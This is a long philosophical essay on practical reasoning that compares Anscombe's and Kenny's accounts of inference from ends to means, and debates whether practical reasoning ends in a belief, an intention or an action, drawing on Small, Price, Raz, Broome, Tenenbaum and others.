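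One can also add something to the man's end. If he chose tripes over a pill, the argument goes, he must have had a reason, such as that tripes are nicer to eat. His real objective was therefore to get Vitamin X as pleasantly as possible, and for that he had to have the tripes. Small replies that he may have had no reason to choose one over the other. Even if he did take the tripes because they were nicer, he need not have been aiming at the greatest possible pleasure all along. He could have taken the pill because it was quicker, without giving up any end he had. The claim may also be empty, since often the only evidence that someone thought a means the best is that he took it.

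In *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning* (1986), the American philosopher Bruce Aune defends ordinary logic without trying to validate inferences to sufficient means. He argues that an intention is either realised or unrealised, and that an intention to write a letter is realised exactly when it is true that the person will write one. We can therefore work out what follows from intentions from what follows from the corresponding statements. On this account, reasoning from "I will bring about E" and "If I do A, I shall bring about E" to "I will do A" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Aune points out that robbing a miserly uncle might get me the money I want, yet deciding to rob him might be irrational. He concludes that people do not normally deduce their choices. Their information makes a choice reasonable or rash, and judging which it is requires a theory of degrees of belief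 and of preferences that goes well beyond formal logic.

This position is consistent, but it makes logic of very little use in assessing means. A man who wants Vitamin X and eats sawdust has made a mistake that the man with the tripes has not, yet by Aune's deductive rules both have taken an invalid step.

### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

Those who think that practical reasoning has a validity of its own often start from the fact that intentions can be reasonable. As Mitchell (1990) reconstructs their thinking in *Validity and Practical Reasoning*, it is natural to call an intention reasonable if a person could reach it by reasoning well about what to do. One may then suppose that good reasoning about what to do must meet different conditions from good reasoning about what is so. Kenny had proposed such conditions in 1966 in "Practical Inference", a title Anscombe's essay now shares.

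According to Small, Kenny began with the purpose of rules of inference. The rules of theoretical reasoning ensure that we never pass from something true to something false. In reasoning about what to do, we want rules that never take us from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that will not. Kenny called the property these practical rules must preserve *satisfactoriness*. A plan is satisfactory, relative to an objective, if carrying it out would achieve that objective.

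He wrote objectives and plans as fiats, the sentences with exclamation marks that specify how things are to be. His central rule is that *p!* follows from *q!* whenever *q* follows from *p* in ordinary logic. The order is reversed because a plan must be enough to achieve its objective. When *q* follows from *p*, *q* is true whenever *p* is, so a person who wants *q* can safely adopt *p* as her plan. If she wants *p*, however, she cannot safely settle for *q*, since *q* might come about without *p*.

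A commuter's objective might be "I drive to work or I take the train to work!". In ordinary logic, "I drive to work" entails "I drive to work or I take the train to work", so Kenny's rule lets him infer "I drive to work!" from his objective.

The man with the tripes needs a belief as well as an objective. From "I eat some of this" and "This contains Vitamin X", it follows that "I get some Vitamin X". For such mixed cases, Kenny's rule swaps the premise and conclusion that become fiats, but keeps the belief as a premise because the man relies on it and is not trying to make it true. So from "I get some Vitamin X!" and "This contains Vitamin X", he may infer "I eat some of this!".

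| | Ordinary logic | Logic of satisfactoriness |
|---|---|---|
| The commuter | From "I drive" to "I drive or I take the train" | From "I drive or I take the train!" to "I drive!" |
| The man over sixty | From "I eat some of this" and "This contains Vitamin X" to "I get some Vitamin X" | From "I get some Vitamin X!" and "This contains Vitamin X" to "I eat some of this!" |

The commuter could also have inferred "I take the train to work!", although he cannot travel both ways on the same morning. In ordinary logic, by contrast, true premises never validly lead to two conclusions that exclude each other. This is not a problem for Kenny, because his rules are for finding satisfactory plans, and a person may adopt any of these but need not adopt a particular one.

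### Means that are needed but not enough

Kenny's logic handles the case of the man over sixty, but not the cases that ordinary logic could handle. Anscombe complained that it "curiously and comically" excluded inferences to merely necessary means.

In Brown's example of such a means, a collector's house is on fire, and he can save his baseball cards only if he goes in. From "I save the cards!" and "If I save the cards, I go in", Kenny's rule does not yield "I go in!", because he could go in without saving the cards. Yet going in seems a perfectly intelligible conclusion for him to draw.

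Kenny had already defended the exclusion in 1966 as "perfectly correct", because a plan that consists only of going in will not save any cards. As Brown says, it is not reasonable to go in for cards that are clearly doomed. But suppose the collector knows where the cards are and can get out again. Kenny's rules permit him to adopt the whole plan of going in, picking up the cards and carrying them out. Since no part is enough to guarantee the whole, they do not permit him to pass from that plan to any one part of it, even going in, which he has to do first.

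Anscombe also needs to explain how the collector reasons, and Small finds it "a bit of a mystery" how she would do so. In her account of sufficient means, someone who wants *p* and knows that if *r* then *p* reasons backwards along the conditional, from *p!* to *r!*. The collector's conditional is "If I save the cards, I go in", but he seems to reason forwards, from saving the cards to going in. If practical reasoners may use a conditional in either direction, they are treating every "if" as "if and only if".

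A further danger concerns side effects. The man at the pump knows that he cannot fill the cistern without wearing out the washer. "If I fill the cistern, the washer wears" has the same form as "If I fill the cistern, I move the handle". If that form alone allowed him to reason from filling the cistern to moving the handle, it would also allow him to reason to wearing out the washer, as something he is to bring about for the sake of the water. Anscombe can reply that practical reasoning is a search for means, and that the wear on the washer is not a means to anything. Small accepts that this excludes the washer. But the reply does not explain how the man may reason from his end to something merely necessary for it, such as moving the handle.

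Small finds a solution in Kenny's own defence of the exclusion. In ordinary logic, *p* alone is not enough to prove "*p* and *q*", because we need *q* as well. Conversely, in practical reasoning, a person who has the plan "*p* and *q*!" may go on to *p!* only together with *q!*. The collector first reasons to a plan that would save the cards, and then adopts each of its parts together with the others. He reasons to going in as one part of a sufficient plan, and never uses "If I save the cards, I go in" as a premise. Conditionals of that kind threatened to bring in side effects, so Small concludes that his repair keeps side effects out.

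As a purely formal rule, however, the repair does not exclude them. If pumping is enough to fill the cistern, then pumping and wearing out the washer are together enough, because adding a condition to a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. Wearing out the washer could then count as part of the plan. To exclude it, we have to require that each part of a plan contribute something to the result, which is a requirement on means and not on entailment. Small's account as a whole avoids the problem because he makes that requirement elsewhere in his essay.

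Small also admits that the rule needs refining, because people often act before they have a complete plan. The collector may go in without knowing where his cards are. Small thinks this is reasonable only if the collector can reasonably expect to discover what else he must do, and to do it when the time comes. Brown requires only that the collector think or hope he can find some plan. Brown's condition seems better, at least when much is at stake. A father who goes into the house for his child may have only a slim hope, and we would not say he was reasoning badly.

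If something is a means because it is sufficient for an end, it is not obvious that being necessary as well adds anything. Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher of practical reasoning, thinks we have a stronger case for a means that is both necessary and sufficient than for one that is merely sufficient. Small disagrees. Suppose the man over sixty discovers that all the vitamin pills on sale are fakes, so only the tripes will give him Vitamin X. He has learned that there is no case for taking the pills, but the case for the tripes is unchanged.

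### Arbitrary additions

In ordinary logic, *p* follows from "*p* and *q*", so under Kenny's rule "*p* and *q*!" follows from *p!*, for any *q*. A man who wants to post a letter may therefore infer that he is to post it and hum a tune. Anscombe thought this absurd, and a sign that something was wrong with the whole approach.

Kenny knew of this result and had a defence. He thought that people disliked such inferences because they imagined cases in which it would be wrong to do the extra thing. In those cases, he said, avoiding it should be among the person's objectives. If the man is posting his letter during a funeral and wants to be quiet, a plan that includes humming does not satisfy all his objectives, and so it does not follow from them. If he has no reason to be quiet, humming does not harm the plan. The rules also do not require him to hum, but only permit it.

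This misses what Anscombe found absurd. She agreed that doing two things is often a way of doing one of them. For example, a woman who needs one battery may have to buy two because the shop sells them in pairs. But humming does not help get a letter into a postbox. Anthony Price, a philosopher quoted by Small, says that a person who moves from "I will do this" to "I will do this and that" may get no closer to doing this, and so cannot be making the inference for the sake of doing it.

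Kenny might have pointed out that ordinary logic also permits useless inferences. "It is raining" entails "it is raining or Paris is in Spain", but nobody has any use for that conclusion. Small himself remarks that it is hard to make sense of a person's believing "*p* or *q*" on the ground that *p*. Price's earlier paper, *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004), gives a similar example about action. "I will go to Paris by train" entails "I will go to Paris by train or plane", but it would be very hard to present that step as practical reasoning. So some steps will be useless whether we follow entailments forwards or backwards. The humming example therefore does not refute Kenny's rules as an account of which plans would satisfy a desire, but it does show that reasoning about what to do involves more than finding such plans.

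Kenny later accepted something close to this. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) he agreed with a point of Anscombe's and wrote that his logic dealt only with relations between states of affairs, considered as things that would satisfy wants. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* quotes his remark that, unless he supplemented it with a logic of the description of action, it would be a "wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers". A fairy godmother only has to wish for a state of affairs that includes what her client wants, whereas the rest of us have to find something we can do that will lead to it.

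### Whether a separate logic is needed

Anscombe's most general objection was that Kenny's logic is superfluous. To find out whether *p!* follows from *q!*, we only need to check whether *q* follows from *p* in ordinary logic. If practical reasoning is a mirror image of theoretical reasoning, the same connections can serve both, as in her example of the plants. Brown describes another of her examples, a man trying to assemble one of several committees. He wants to make it true that he has achieved his end, and he does so by bringing about some set of conditions sufficient for its truth. The proof that those conditions suffice is an ordinary deduction.

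In *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), Kenny conceded that it was perhaps misleading to speak of two logics. If a logic is a set of logical truths, he wrote, "one and the same logic is exploited in both theoretical and practical reasoning". He added that the two kinds of reasoning exploit these truths through different patterns of inference.

The concession depends on what we mean by a logic. If we mean a set of rules that permit certain steps, we can still say that practical and theoretical reasoning have different logics. The man may go from wanting Vitamin X to eating this dish, but a doctor who finds Vitamin X in his blood cannot conclude that he ate this dish, since he could have taken a pill. Anscombe would not have minded this way of speaking, as long as nobody took it to imply a special kind of entailment.

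Anscombe's account has a greater advantage over Kenny's in what it explains. She starts from the fact that a practical reasoner is trying to achieve something by acting. It follows that the reasoner's conditionals are of practical use only when they concern future matters the reasoner can affect, and that humming is no part of posting a letter. Kenny starts from rules about fiats. As Small observes, he has to add a condition restricting the content of fiats to future matters, and the reason for adding it is that people use this sort of reasoning in order to act. Small goes further than Anscombe and puts the notion of a means into the premises.

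### Price's argument about hangovers

Price thinks that neither version works, because steps from an end to a means are not logical inferences. In a 2008 book, *Contextuality in Practical Reason*, which Small discusses, he argues that a logical inference must allow *contraposition*. If *B* follows from *A*, then it must follow that *A* is false if *B* is false. For example, if her being in Paris implies that she is in France, then her not being in France implies that she is not in Paris.

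Suppose that my end is not to have a hangover. I might reason from "I will not have a hangover" to "I won't drink five double whiskies", which is a necessary means. Or I might reason to "I won't drink anything", which is a sufficient means. Price says that if these are logical inferences, I must also be willing to reason in the contrapositive direction:

- From "I will drink five double whiskies" to "I will have a hangover". This makes sense, but a hangover is a consequence of the whiskies and not a means to them.
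- From "I will drink something" to "I will have a hangover". This makes no sense, because a person can have one drink and feel fine the next day.

Price concludes that there is no logical inference from an intention to achieve an end to an intention to take the means, whether the means is necessary or sufficient.

Small answers that giving up an end is different from adopting the opposite end. If I know that five double whiskies will give me a hangover and I drink them anyway, I may have to give up my objective of avoiding a hangover, but I have not made it my objective to have one. The difference is like that between not believing that it will rain and believing that it will not. The second inference relies on the premise that if I drink no alcohol, I will not have a hangover. I can accept that premise and still have a small glass of wine, because I have rejected only one sufficient means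 to my end and can adopt another, such as stopping after one glass.

Small reports Kay Cho's rejoinder that contraposing the practical inference from avoiding a hangover to not drinking gives an absurd result: someone who pursues a hangover in order to drink alcohol. Small replies with a partygoer who wants an alcoholic drink, does not care about hangovers, and faces two unmarked bowls of punch. Someone warns him that the orange one will give him a hangover, so he chooses it.

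The partygoer does use the connection between alcohol and hangovers, but he uses the hangover as a sign that there is alcohol in the bowl. His means of getting alcohol is to drink the orange punch. So Cho's absurdity remains, and it again shows that something can be a sufficient condition of what I want without being a way of getting it. This is a problem for the view that practical inference consists only of logical relations between fiats. Anscombe can accept it, since her conditionals contrapose like any others. If no alcohol means no hangover, then a hangover means there was some alcohol, and a host who finds his guest hungover can draw that conclusion. But it doesn't follow that anyone could put the contraposed conditional to practical use.

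### Further considerations and declined conclusions

The man over sixty may be right about Vitamin X and still have good reason not to eat the tripes. Small mentions that he may be a vegetarian or full, that tripes are relatively high in cholesterol, and that someone else may have a claim to these. Unlike deductive reasoning, good practical reasoning is *defeasible*, which means that further premises can defeat it even if all the original ones were true.

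The man thinks that eating from the dish will give him Vitamin X, and he also takes eating from it to be a good thing to do. His being full, the cholesterol and the other person's claim affect only whether he would do well to eat the tripes. Eating them would still give him Vitamin X. The conditional that Anscombe and Kenny rely on can therefore be secure even when the case for acting on it is not.

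Kenny can allow for defeat by adding objectives. Eating tripes is a satisfactory plan for a man who only wants Vitamin X, but not for one who also wants to avoid meat. The same move gives a different verdict on Aune's miserly uncle. Robbing him would satisfy "I get some money!", so the inference is in order relative to that objective, but it would not satisfy "I get some money and treat my uncle decently!". We object to the robbery because nobody should have the first objective without the second, not because the reasoner has committed a fallacy. However, no one can list everything they want, or want to avoid, before making an everyday decision.

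*On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* suggests that when a person judges that doing something is sufficient for his end, he may simply add the premise, "And there is nothing that excludes my doing" it. The reasoning could then no longer be defeated while all its premises were true, because any defeating fact would show that one of them was false. But he still has to find out whether the added premise is true, and that may be the hardest part of his deliberation.

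Defeasibility is not unique to practical reasoning, since much theoretical reasoning rests on evidence that falls short of proof. A doctor who sees a rash may reasonably conclude that the patient has measles, and a blood test may then show that he does not. Practical reasoning is more like this than like deductive argument.

Even if nothing counts against the tripes, the man could take a pill instead and be none the worse for it. His reasoning therefore still seems to be ruled out by Joseph Raz's claim that relying on the premises of a valid argument while refusing its conclusion always involves some defect. Aune rejects a similar condition, which he finds in the work of R. M. Hare and D. S. Clarke, that an inference is valid only if anyone who endorses the premises is committed to endorsing the conclusion in the same manner. He also points out that we need not draw every conclusion open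 to us. A person who accepts "*P* and *Q*" may not wish to say "*Q* although *P*", even though it follows, because "although" would give the wrong impression. This does little to undermine Raz's claim, which is about rejecting a conclusion, not leaving it unsaid. Someone who accepted "*P* and *Q*" but called "*Q* although *P*" false would surely have made a mistake.

Kenny's reversal suggests a better reply. If *q* follows from *p*, then *p* cannot be true while *q* is false, so anyone who accepts *p* and rejects *q* makes a mistake. Practical reasoning runs from *q!* to *p!*, but the entailment still excludes *p* without *q*, so the corresponding mistake is to adopt the means and reject the end. A man makes this mistake if he sets out to eat the tripes, knows that they will give him Vitamin X, and is determined to get no Vitamin X. His aims cannot both succeed, which is as clear a defect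 as any that Raz has in mind. The man who wants Vitamin X and passes over the tripes has no such conflict in his aims. If he also passed over the pills and everything else that he knew would work, we could say that he was failing to pursue his end, but there would be no single conclusion that he was wrong to refuse.

Raz avoids the problem differently, by treating practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning about whether conclusions such as "I ought to do such-and-such" are true. On his view, a person who accepts premises that prove such a conclusion cannot reject it without fault.

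## The view that practical reasoning ends in a belief or an intention

Suppose Ruth has a job interview in York at noon. The evening before, she looks up the trains and finds that the 10.15 is the last one that will get her there in time. The next morning she catches it. Philosophers disagree about where her reasoning ended. Anscombe would say that its conclusion was catching the train. Joseph Raz would say that Ruth had finished reasoning once she believed that she ought to catch it. Others hold that she finished when she came to intend to catch it, and some of them add that this intention was itself a belief that she would catch it.

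Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, describes a similar line of thought about a trip to Paris and gives it two possible endings, "So, I'll book now" and the act of booking. The choice matters because if practical reasoning ends in an attitude, the action comes afterwards, and something further must connect it with the person's reasons. If the action is the conclusion, it already has the place in practical reasoning that a belief has in theoretical reasoning.

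Brunero points out in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* that the dispute is about where reasoning properly ends. If the telephone had rung while Ruth was still comparing trains, her reasoning would have stopped without reaching a conclusion.

### A belief about what one ought to do

Raz thinks that all reasoning ends in belief, and that practical reasoning differs from the rest only in its subject. Ruth starts from facts about the interview and the timetable and comes to believe that she has conclusive reason to catch the 10.15. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz describes a pattern of inference that he considers fundamental here: people have reason to do whatever will bring them into line with the reasons they already have. Ruth has reason to be at the interview, and catching the train will get her there, so she has reason to catch the train. A friend could reason the same way on her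 behalf.

This view explains hindsight well. Suppose Ruth misses the train and concludes the next day, from the same facts, that she ought to have caught it. According to Brunero, Raz thinks this reasoning may hardly differ from reasoning about what to do tomorrow. But nobody can intend to have caught yesterday's train, so those who think practical reasoning ends in an intention must say that only the reasoning about tomorrow is practical.

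Anscombe would call both arguments theoretical, since each argues that something is true. Alvarez objects that a person can conclude "I ought to do this" and never decide to do it, so the conclusion is not yet practical. Often the premises do not even establish an "ought". If cycling to work is faster and walking is more relaxing, these facts may support either option without implying that I ought to choose it.

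Raz can accept both points. When there are two good options, the belief may simply be that there is sufficient reason for each, and the will then chooses between them. As *Beyond Rationalism* reports, he thinks that reason informs and limits the will but leaves it "an autonomous role in action". He therefore agrees with Alvarez that there is a gap between judging and deciding, but he does not think that reasoning has to close it. Silverstein, in *Ethics and Practical Reasoning*, instead distinguishes practical reasoning from ethical reasoning. Thinking about what to do usually ends in an intention, he says, while ethical reasoning is about which practical reasoning is sound. Ruth's "I ought to catch it" would then assess her practical reasoning rather than conclude it.

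A harder case for Raz is a person who reasons well in pursuit of something he thinks he ought not to do. Brunero imagines someone who believes he ought to stay in tonight but intends to go to a party, and sees that the only way there is up 27th Street. He forms the intention to drive up 27th Street while believing that he ought not to. Raz could say that the man's reasoning ends in the belief that 27th Street is the way to the party. But then it reaches no conclusion about what he ought to do, though it is as good an example of working out the means to an end as Ruth's.

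Brunero himself thinks practical reasoning can end either in an intention or in a belief about what one has reason to do. In his view, such a belief can sometimes guide further planning just as an intention does.

### A belief about what one will do

Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something is, at least in part, believing that one will do it. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended versions of this view. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, says that one of its attractions is economy. If intentions are beliefs, we may be able to explain some of the standards for intentions by the standards for beliefs, rather than assuming two separate sets.

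One such standard is that a person's plans should be consistent. If Ruth intends to be in York at noon and also intends to be at her dentist's in Leeds at noon, then on the cognitivist view she believes that she will be in two places at once. Another standard is that people who intend an end should intend the means they know they need. Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, reconstructs how a cognitivist might explain this. If Ruth intends to be at the interview but does not intend to catch the train, then:

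- She believes that she will be at the interview.
- She believes that she will not be there unless she catches the 10.15.
- She believes that she will not catch the 10.15 unless she intends to.
- She believes that she does not intend to.

These beliefs cannot all be true, so her failure to intend the means would be a case of inconsistent belief.

The explanation assumes that people know what they do and do not intend, which Broome disputes with a counterexample. A man who always shops on Fridays learns in July that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, so he decides to shop on the Thursday that week. In early August this slips his mind, and if asked, he would say that he was going to shop on the Friday. He still has the intention to shop on the Thursday, because when the week comes he will remember it and act on it. If he now fails to intend something that his Thursday trip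 requires, his intentions are out of order but his beliefs need not be inconsistent. A cognitivist could reply that the standard applies only to intentions that people know they have. Broome answers that nobody restricts the standards for belief in this way, and that the only reason for the restriction is to save the theory.

The explanation also assumes that Ruth believes she will do what she takes herself to intend. Broome accepts this, though he notes that even the weaker claim that people *normally* believe they will do what they intend is controversial. If Ruth has slept through her alarm three times this month, she may intend to catch the 10.15 while believing she has at most an even chance of catching it. A cognitivist can reply that she intends only to try, but she will plan her morning around catching the train and will not be satisfied with having tried.

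Ratoff takes cognitivism further than most of its defenders. Velleman holds that people tend to act as they expect to act, but he treats desires as a separate kind of attitude that can give reasons that are not evidence. Ratoff tries to reduce desires, intentions and practical reasons to beliefs and evidence. On his account, Ruth has learnt from experience what sorts of things she pursues for their own sake, and she predicts that she will pursue one of them now. She then infers that she will most likely bring it about by catching the train, and this prediction is her intention to catch the train.

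On this view, all evidence about what we will do could wrongly count as a reason to do it. As Ratoff says, past experience may convince me that I will offend my host, but that is no reason to offend her. He therefore counts evidence as a reason only if it is evidence that the person will do something as an end, or as a means to one, and helps bring the action about in the right way. He also has to distinguish what Ruth intends from what she merely foresees, such as wearing down her heels on the way to the station, and he tries to do this by appealing to the content of her beliefs.

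If Ratoff is right, Anscombe's grower is a kind of observer. She predicts that there will be spectacular growth and infers that she will cause it by using XYZ. But it is hard to see how evidence alone could lead her to choose between equally good means. If there had been two suitable trains and Ruth had no habit of taking either, she could not have worked out from her evidence which one she would catch, yet she could easily have decided. A cognitivist may say that she can form either belief, because whichever she forms will make itself true. In that case, however, her earlier evidence did not show which train she would catch, and she formed the belief by deciding.

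Broome gives a related reason for distinguishing the two kinds of reasoning. If Ruth believes that she will be at the interview, and that she will not be there unless she catches the 10.15, she can apparently infer by ordinary logic that she will catch it. But she also knows that she will not catch it unless she intends to. Until she has that intention, she cannot believe the conclusion, even though the inference is correct. She cannot form the intention by theoretical reasoning, so she has to form it by practical reasoning, and the belief then comes with it.

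### A further intention

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have limited time to think. In a passage Brunero quotes, Bratman says that deliberation would have little influence on what we do if it could affect only what we do at the time. Ruth chose her train the night before, so she does not have to reconsider it over breakfast, though news of a strike would give her reason to. She can also use her decision as a starting point for further reasoning, for instance about when to set her alarm.

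Broome describes reasoning as a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause her to acquire another, as she follows a rule that applies to what those attitudes are about. In practical reasoning the rule must also depend on whether each attitude is a belief or an intention, since "I shall be at the interview" can express either. He therefore marks each proposition as believed or intended. Like Anscombe's exclamation mark, this shows what the reasoner is doing with the proposition without adding "I intend" to it.

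One might expect a rule that runs from an intention to attend a conference, and a belief that one will not attend unless one registers, to an intention to register. Broome rejects this rule, although it looks like *modus ponens*. Suppose a man has left the registration to his secretary. He should not then conclude that he is to register himself. Or suppose he can get to the conference only by taking a lift with an efficient colleague, who will see to it that he registers. Registering is then a side effect of taking the lift and not a means of attending. Broome's rule therefore has two conditions. Where *e* is the end and *m* the means, a person may reason as follows:

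- She intends *e*.
- She believes that *m* is a means implied by *e*. This means that if *m* were not so, then because of that *e* would not be so.
- She believes that *m* is up to her. This means that if she did not intend *m*, then because of that *m* would not be so.
- So she intends *m*.

The word "because" also rules out counting the wear on the washer as a means implied by the end of the man at the pump. He cannot fill the cistern without wearing out the washer, but if the washer did not wear, that would not be what kept the cistern empty.

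A means can be implied by an end without being indispensable. Ruth could get to York by taxi, but if she would never pay for one, missing the train would still make her miss the interview. The rule does not cover Anscombe's man over sixty, because he would have taken a vitamin pill if there had been no tripes. Broome accepts that there must also be a requirement to intend the means one believes best, but says he does not know how to formulate it accurately.

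Broome also used to explain correct reasoning by what rationality *requires*, but he now holds that reasoning is correct when rationality *permits* a person to base the new attitude on the old ones. Rationality requires Ruth to intend to catch the train if she intends to be at the interview, believes that catching the train is a means implied by being there, and believes that catching it depends on her intending it now. She would also meet this requirement if she stopped believing that she needed the train, but it would be absurd for her to give up that belief because she did not intend to catch it. Setiya pointed out that the requirement also takes effect only when Ruth believes that she must form the intention at once, and by then she has no time to reason.

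Broome judges theoretical reasoning by the same standard, so he has a parallel of his own. But he adds that rationality permits us to base one belief on others only if its content can be inferred from theirs, and that practical reasoning has no corresponding constraint. Anscombe thinks it has one, because the grower's choice of XYZ depends on the same connections as the observer's prediction. She can thus say more about why the grower reasons well than Broome, who admits that he has little account of when rationality permits people to base intentions on other attitudes.

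### Missing the train

Suppose Ruth decides in the evening to catch the 10.15, but in the morning her front door lock jams and she misses the train. There was nothing wrong with her reasoning, and it does not seem unfinished. Brunero discusses a similar case, in which someone intends to flip a light switch but finds that his arm is suddenly paralysed. He thinks everyday distractions show the same thing. A man who has decided to buy a coffee may meet a friend on the way and never buy it, though he has finished reasoning about what to drink. In a passage Brunero quotes, Broome says that an action requires physical ability as well as the ability to reason, and that "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us."

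Schumann (2014), in *Practical reasoning as normative reasoning*, argues more bluntly that an action can no more be the conclusion of a syllogism than a banana can, because only something in language can follow from premises. But a belief is not a piece of language either, and what follows from the premises is its content. Anscombe also never claimed that Ruth's premises entail her catching the train. She relies instead on the connection that if Ruth catches it, she will be in York by noon.

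Some cases of interruption are less damaging than they look, because people can be doing something they never finish. Anscombe's man at the pump is already poisoning the household before anyone has drunk the water. The man who meets his friend was on his way to buy a coffee, and Ruth was on her way to catch her train when she struggled with the lock. If an action can be a conclusion while it is still in progress, both reached a conclusion. This reply doesn't cover the paralysed man, who has not begun to do anything, or someone who makes a decision and dies in the night.

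Raz thinks the argument from interruption proves too much. If reasoning can be complete without an action, he says, it can also be complete without an intention. A weak-willed person may judge after faultless reasoning that she ought to get up and catch the train, and still not decide to do it. It would be odd to ask when she will finish reasoning, since all she lacks is resolve. Jonathan Dancy extends the point to belief. A father may recognise that he ought to believe his son is guilty and still be unable to believe it, though he has no more reasoning to do. By the same argument, theoretical reasoning would not end in belief either.

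Brunero replies that Raz and Dancy have chosen unrepresentative cases. He agrees that moving from "I ought to do this" to intending to do it does not seem to be reasoning. But suppose Ruth intends to be at the interview and has just realised that she will need the 10.15. A telephone call then distracts her before she decides to catch it. The call interrupts her reasoning, but nothing that happens after she has decided would. This seems a good reply to Raz, because Brunero finds a difference between intention and action that does not depend on the weak-willed person.

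Several contemporary philosophers, including Dancy, Patricio Fernandez, Christine Korsgaard and Sergio Tenenbaum, hold that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. Dancy thinks of reasoning as working out which response the considerations most favour and then responding in that way. In theoretical reasoning the response is a belief, and in practical reasoning it is an action. He allows that some practical reasoning does not reach an action, but thinks these cases are enough like the central ones, which do, to count as practical reasoning, even if they are imperfect. Brunero replies that the imperfection is in how the person carries out the intention, and that Dancy's central cases include both reasoning and something that comes after it. Raz thinks that Dancy's thesis fails because Dancy misunderstands the nature of reasoning. *P* entails *P*, for instance, but nobody can reason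 from *P* to *P*, so we should not confuse reasoning with the logical relations it draws on.

Alvarez defends a more moderate position, on which the reasoning itself is the same in practical and theoretical thought, and a person makes it practical by using it to reach a goal. The goal determines which facts she considers and when she can stop. Ruth can stop reading the timetable once she has found a suitable train, while a clerk checking it for mistakes has to read to the end. When the time to act is now, Alvarez says, a person need not decide before she acts, because her deciding consists in acting. When the action is still to come, the conclusion may be a decision. Anscombe had said the same in a 1974 comment that Alvarez quotes, which describes the conclusion as "an action or decision". Ruth's jammed door is therefore not an objection to Anscombe's considered view.

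| | Ruth decides to catch the train, but her door jams | Ruth intends to be at the interview and judges that she ought to catch the train, but never decides to |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Her reasoning ended when she judged that she ought to catch it | Her reasoning is complete, and her will has failed |
| Cognitivists | Her reasoning is complete, but her belief that she will catch it proves false | She has yet to conclude that she will catch it |
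| Broome | Her reasoning ended in her intention | Her reasoning is incomplete |
| Dancy | This is an imperfect case of practical reasoning | Her reasoning is incomplete, though that need not make her irrational |
| Alvarez | Her reasoning ended in a decision | She has not reached a practical conclusion |

Alvarez also denies that decisions and actions are as separate as the argument from interruption suggests. If Ruth says that she has decided to catch the train, and then lets it leave without her although nothing has stopped her or changed her mind, we may doubt that she ever decided. This doubt is often fair, but not if she forgot. Like Broome's shopper, she may have had a genuine intention that she wasn't thinking about at the time.

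### What a decision leaves open

Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, argues that an intention comes too early to be the conclusion of practical reasoning. Someone wants to read in the bedroom and decides to turn on the light. His computer is in the shortest path to the switch. If he shoved it aside and damaged it, he would carry out his intention, but his reasoning would not justify what he did, since he would rather keep the computer intact than save a few steps.

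However detailed an intention is, it can be carried out in many ways, some of them foolish. Tenenbaum points out that an agent who intends to reach the switch by a certain path could still flip it with his mouth. If the agent intends instead to turn on the light in a way whose drawbacks do not outweigh the benefit, he still has to find out which way that is. Tenenbaum concludes that practical reasoning has to continue until there is a particular action.

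One could also suppose that the man forms a new intention at every point where he could do something else. Tenenbaum thinks these intentions could hardly be separated from the man's action. He also doubts that they are always there. A beginner at tennis may have to work out the angle of her racket, but a skilled player just hits the ball hard into the open side of the court. She stays in control and would change her shot if a child ran onto the court, but she need not have any intention about the angle.

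In *The conclusion of practical reasoning* (2013), Sarah Paul defends the opposite view, that reasoning ends in an attitude, such as an intention, towards a *type* of action. Ruth's reasons support catching the 10.15, but many different walks to the station would count as doing that, and she just picks one. As Brunero reports, Paul also thinks that people can carry out an intention badly, even irrationally, without having reasoned badly. Paul (2023) later described one of Tenenbaum's main aims as showing that practical reason extends all the way to intentional action.

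Plumping is reasonable when the options differ in no way that matters, as with empty parking spaces. Brunero mentions an example of Anton Ford's in which a man who wants to disarm a bomb has decided to cut a wire but doesn't know which one. Plumping would be mad here, and the man still has reasoning to do. The man with the computer also has reasoning to do if he has not yet thought about how to get past it. But this does not show that he had concluded nothing when he decided to turn on the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes an approach on which reasoning is aimed at a question and ends when the person settles it. Ruth's decision can end one stretch of reasoning and begin another, since she settled in the evening how she would get to York and has to settle in the morning when to leave the house.

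Tenenbaum is right that people still use their intelligence after making a decision, and Paul is right that they can reach a conclusion before acting. Neither point affects Anscombe's claim about the order of means and ends. Ruth's walk to the station has that order however much she reasoned about it.

### Attitudes and what follows from what

Kloosterboer (2022), in *Anscombe's Approach to Rational Capacities*, questions an assumption behind much of this debate. She says that most philosophers try to explain reasoning and intentional action by mental states and the causal relations between them, so they have to say which causal relations are of the right kind. She argues that they cannot do this for intentional action without relying on the idea of intentional action itself.

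Broome faces a similar difficulty over reasoning. He accepts that beliefs can cause other beliefs in ways that are not reasoning, so he requires the reasoner to follow a rule, and he distinguishes basing one attitude on another from merely being caused to have it. But he says he cannot analyse basing and has to treat it as primitive. This would be a serious problem if he wanted to explain reasoning in simpler terms, but it matters less for the main aim of his paper, which is to say when reasoning is correct.

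Kloosterboer proposes instead that reasoning is drawing out implications, which we do when we judge one thing *as following from* another. Ruth sees being in York by noon as following from catching the 10.15. This fits Anscombe's remark, quoted at the start of Kloosterboer's chapter, that inference is "separable from the attitude of the one who is making it". If so, we can learn about the person reasoning by asking which attitude comes last, but not about the connections she relies on.

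But even a neighbour who doesn't want to go to York can see what follows from Ruth's catching the train, so any explanation of why her reasoning is practical must also mention her end.

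## The view that practical thought differs in its premises as well as its use

In Anscombe's example of the plants, the observer and the grower rely on the same two conditionals. The grower's reasoning is practical because she uses them to get something. Some philosophers who follow Anscombe agree that this use makes reasoning practical, but they think it also changes the premises. In their view, someone who reasons in order to act needs a special kind of thought that an onlooker cannot fully share.

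Anselm Müller, from whom Anscombe took the case of the woman who consults a psychiatrist, raised the point in "How Theoretical Is Practical Reason?" (1979), which appeared in a volume of essays for Anscombe. He held that the assumption of a "mirror image connexion" between practical and theoretical reasoning "must be qualified". Small takes this remark as the epigraph to his essay and works out the qualification in detail.

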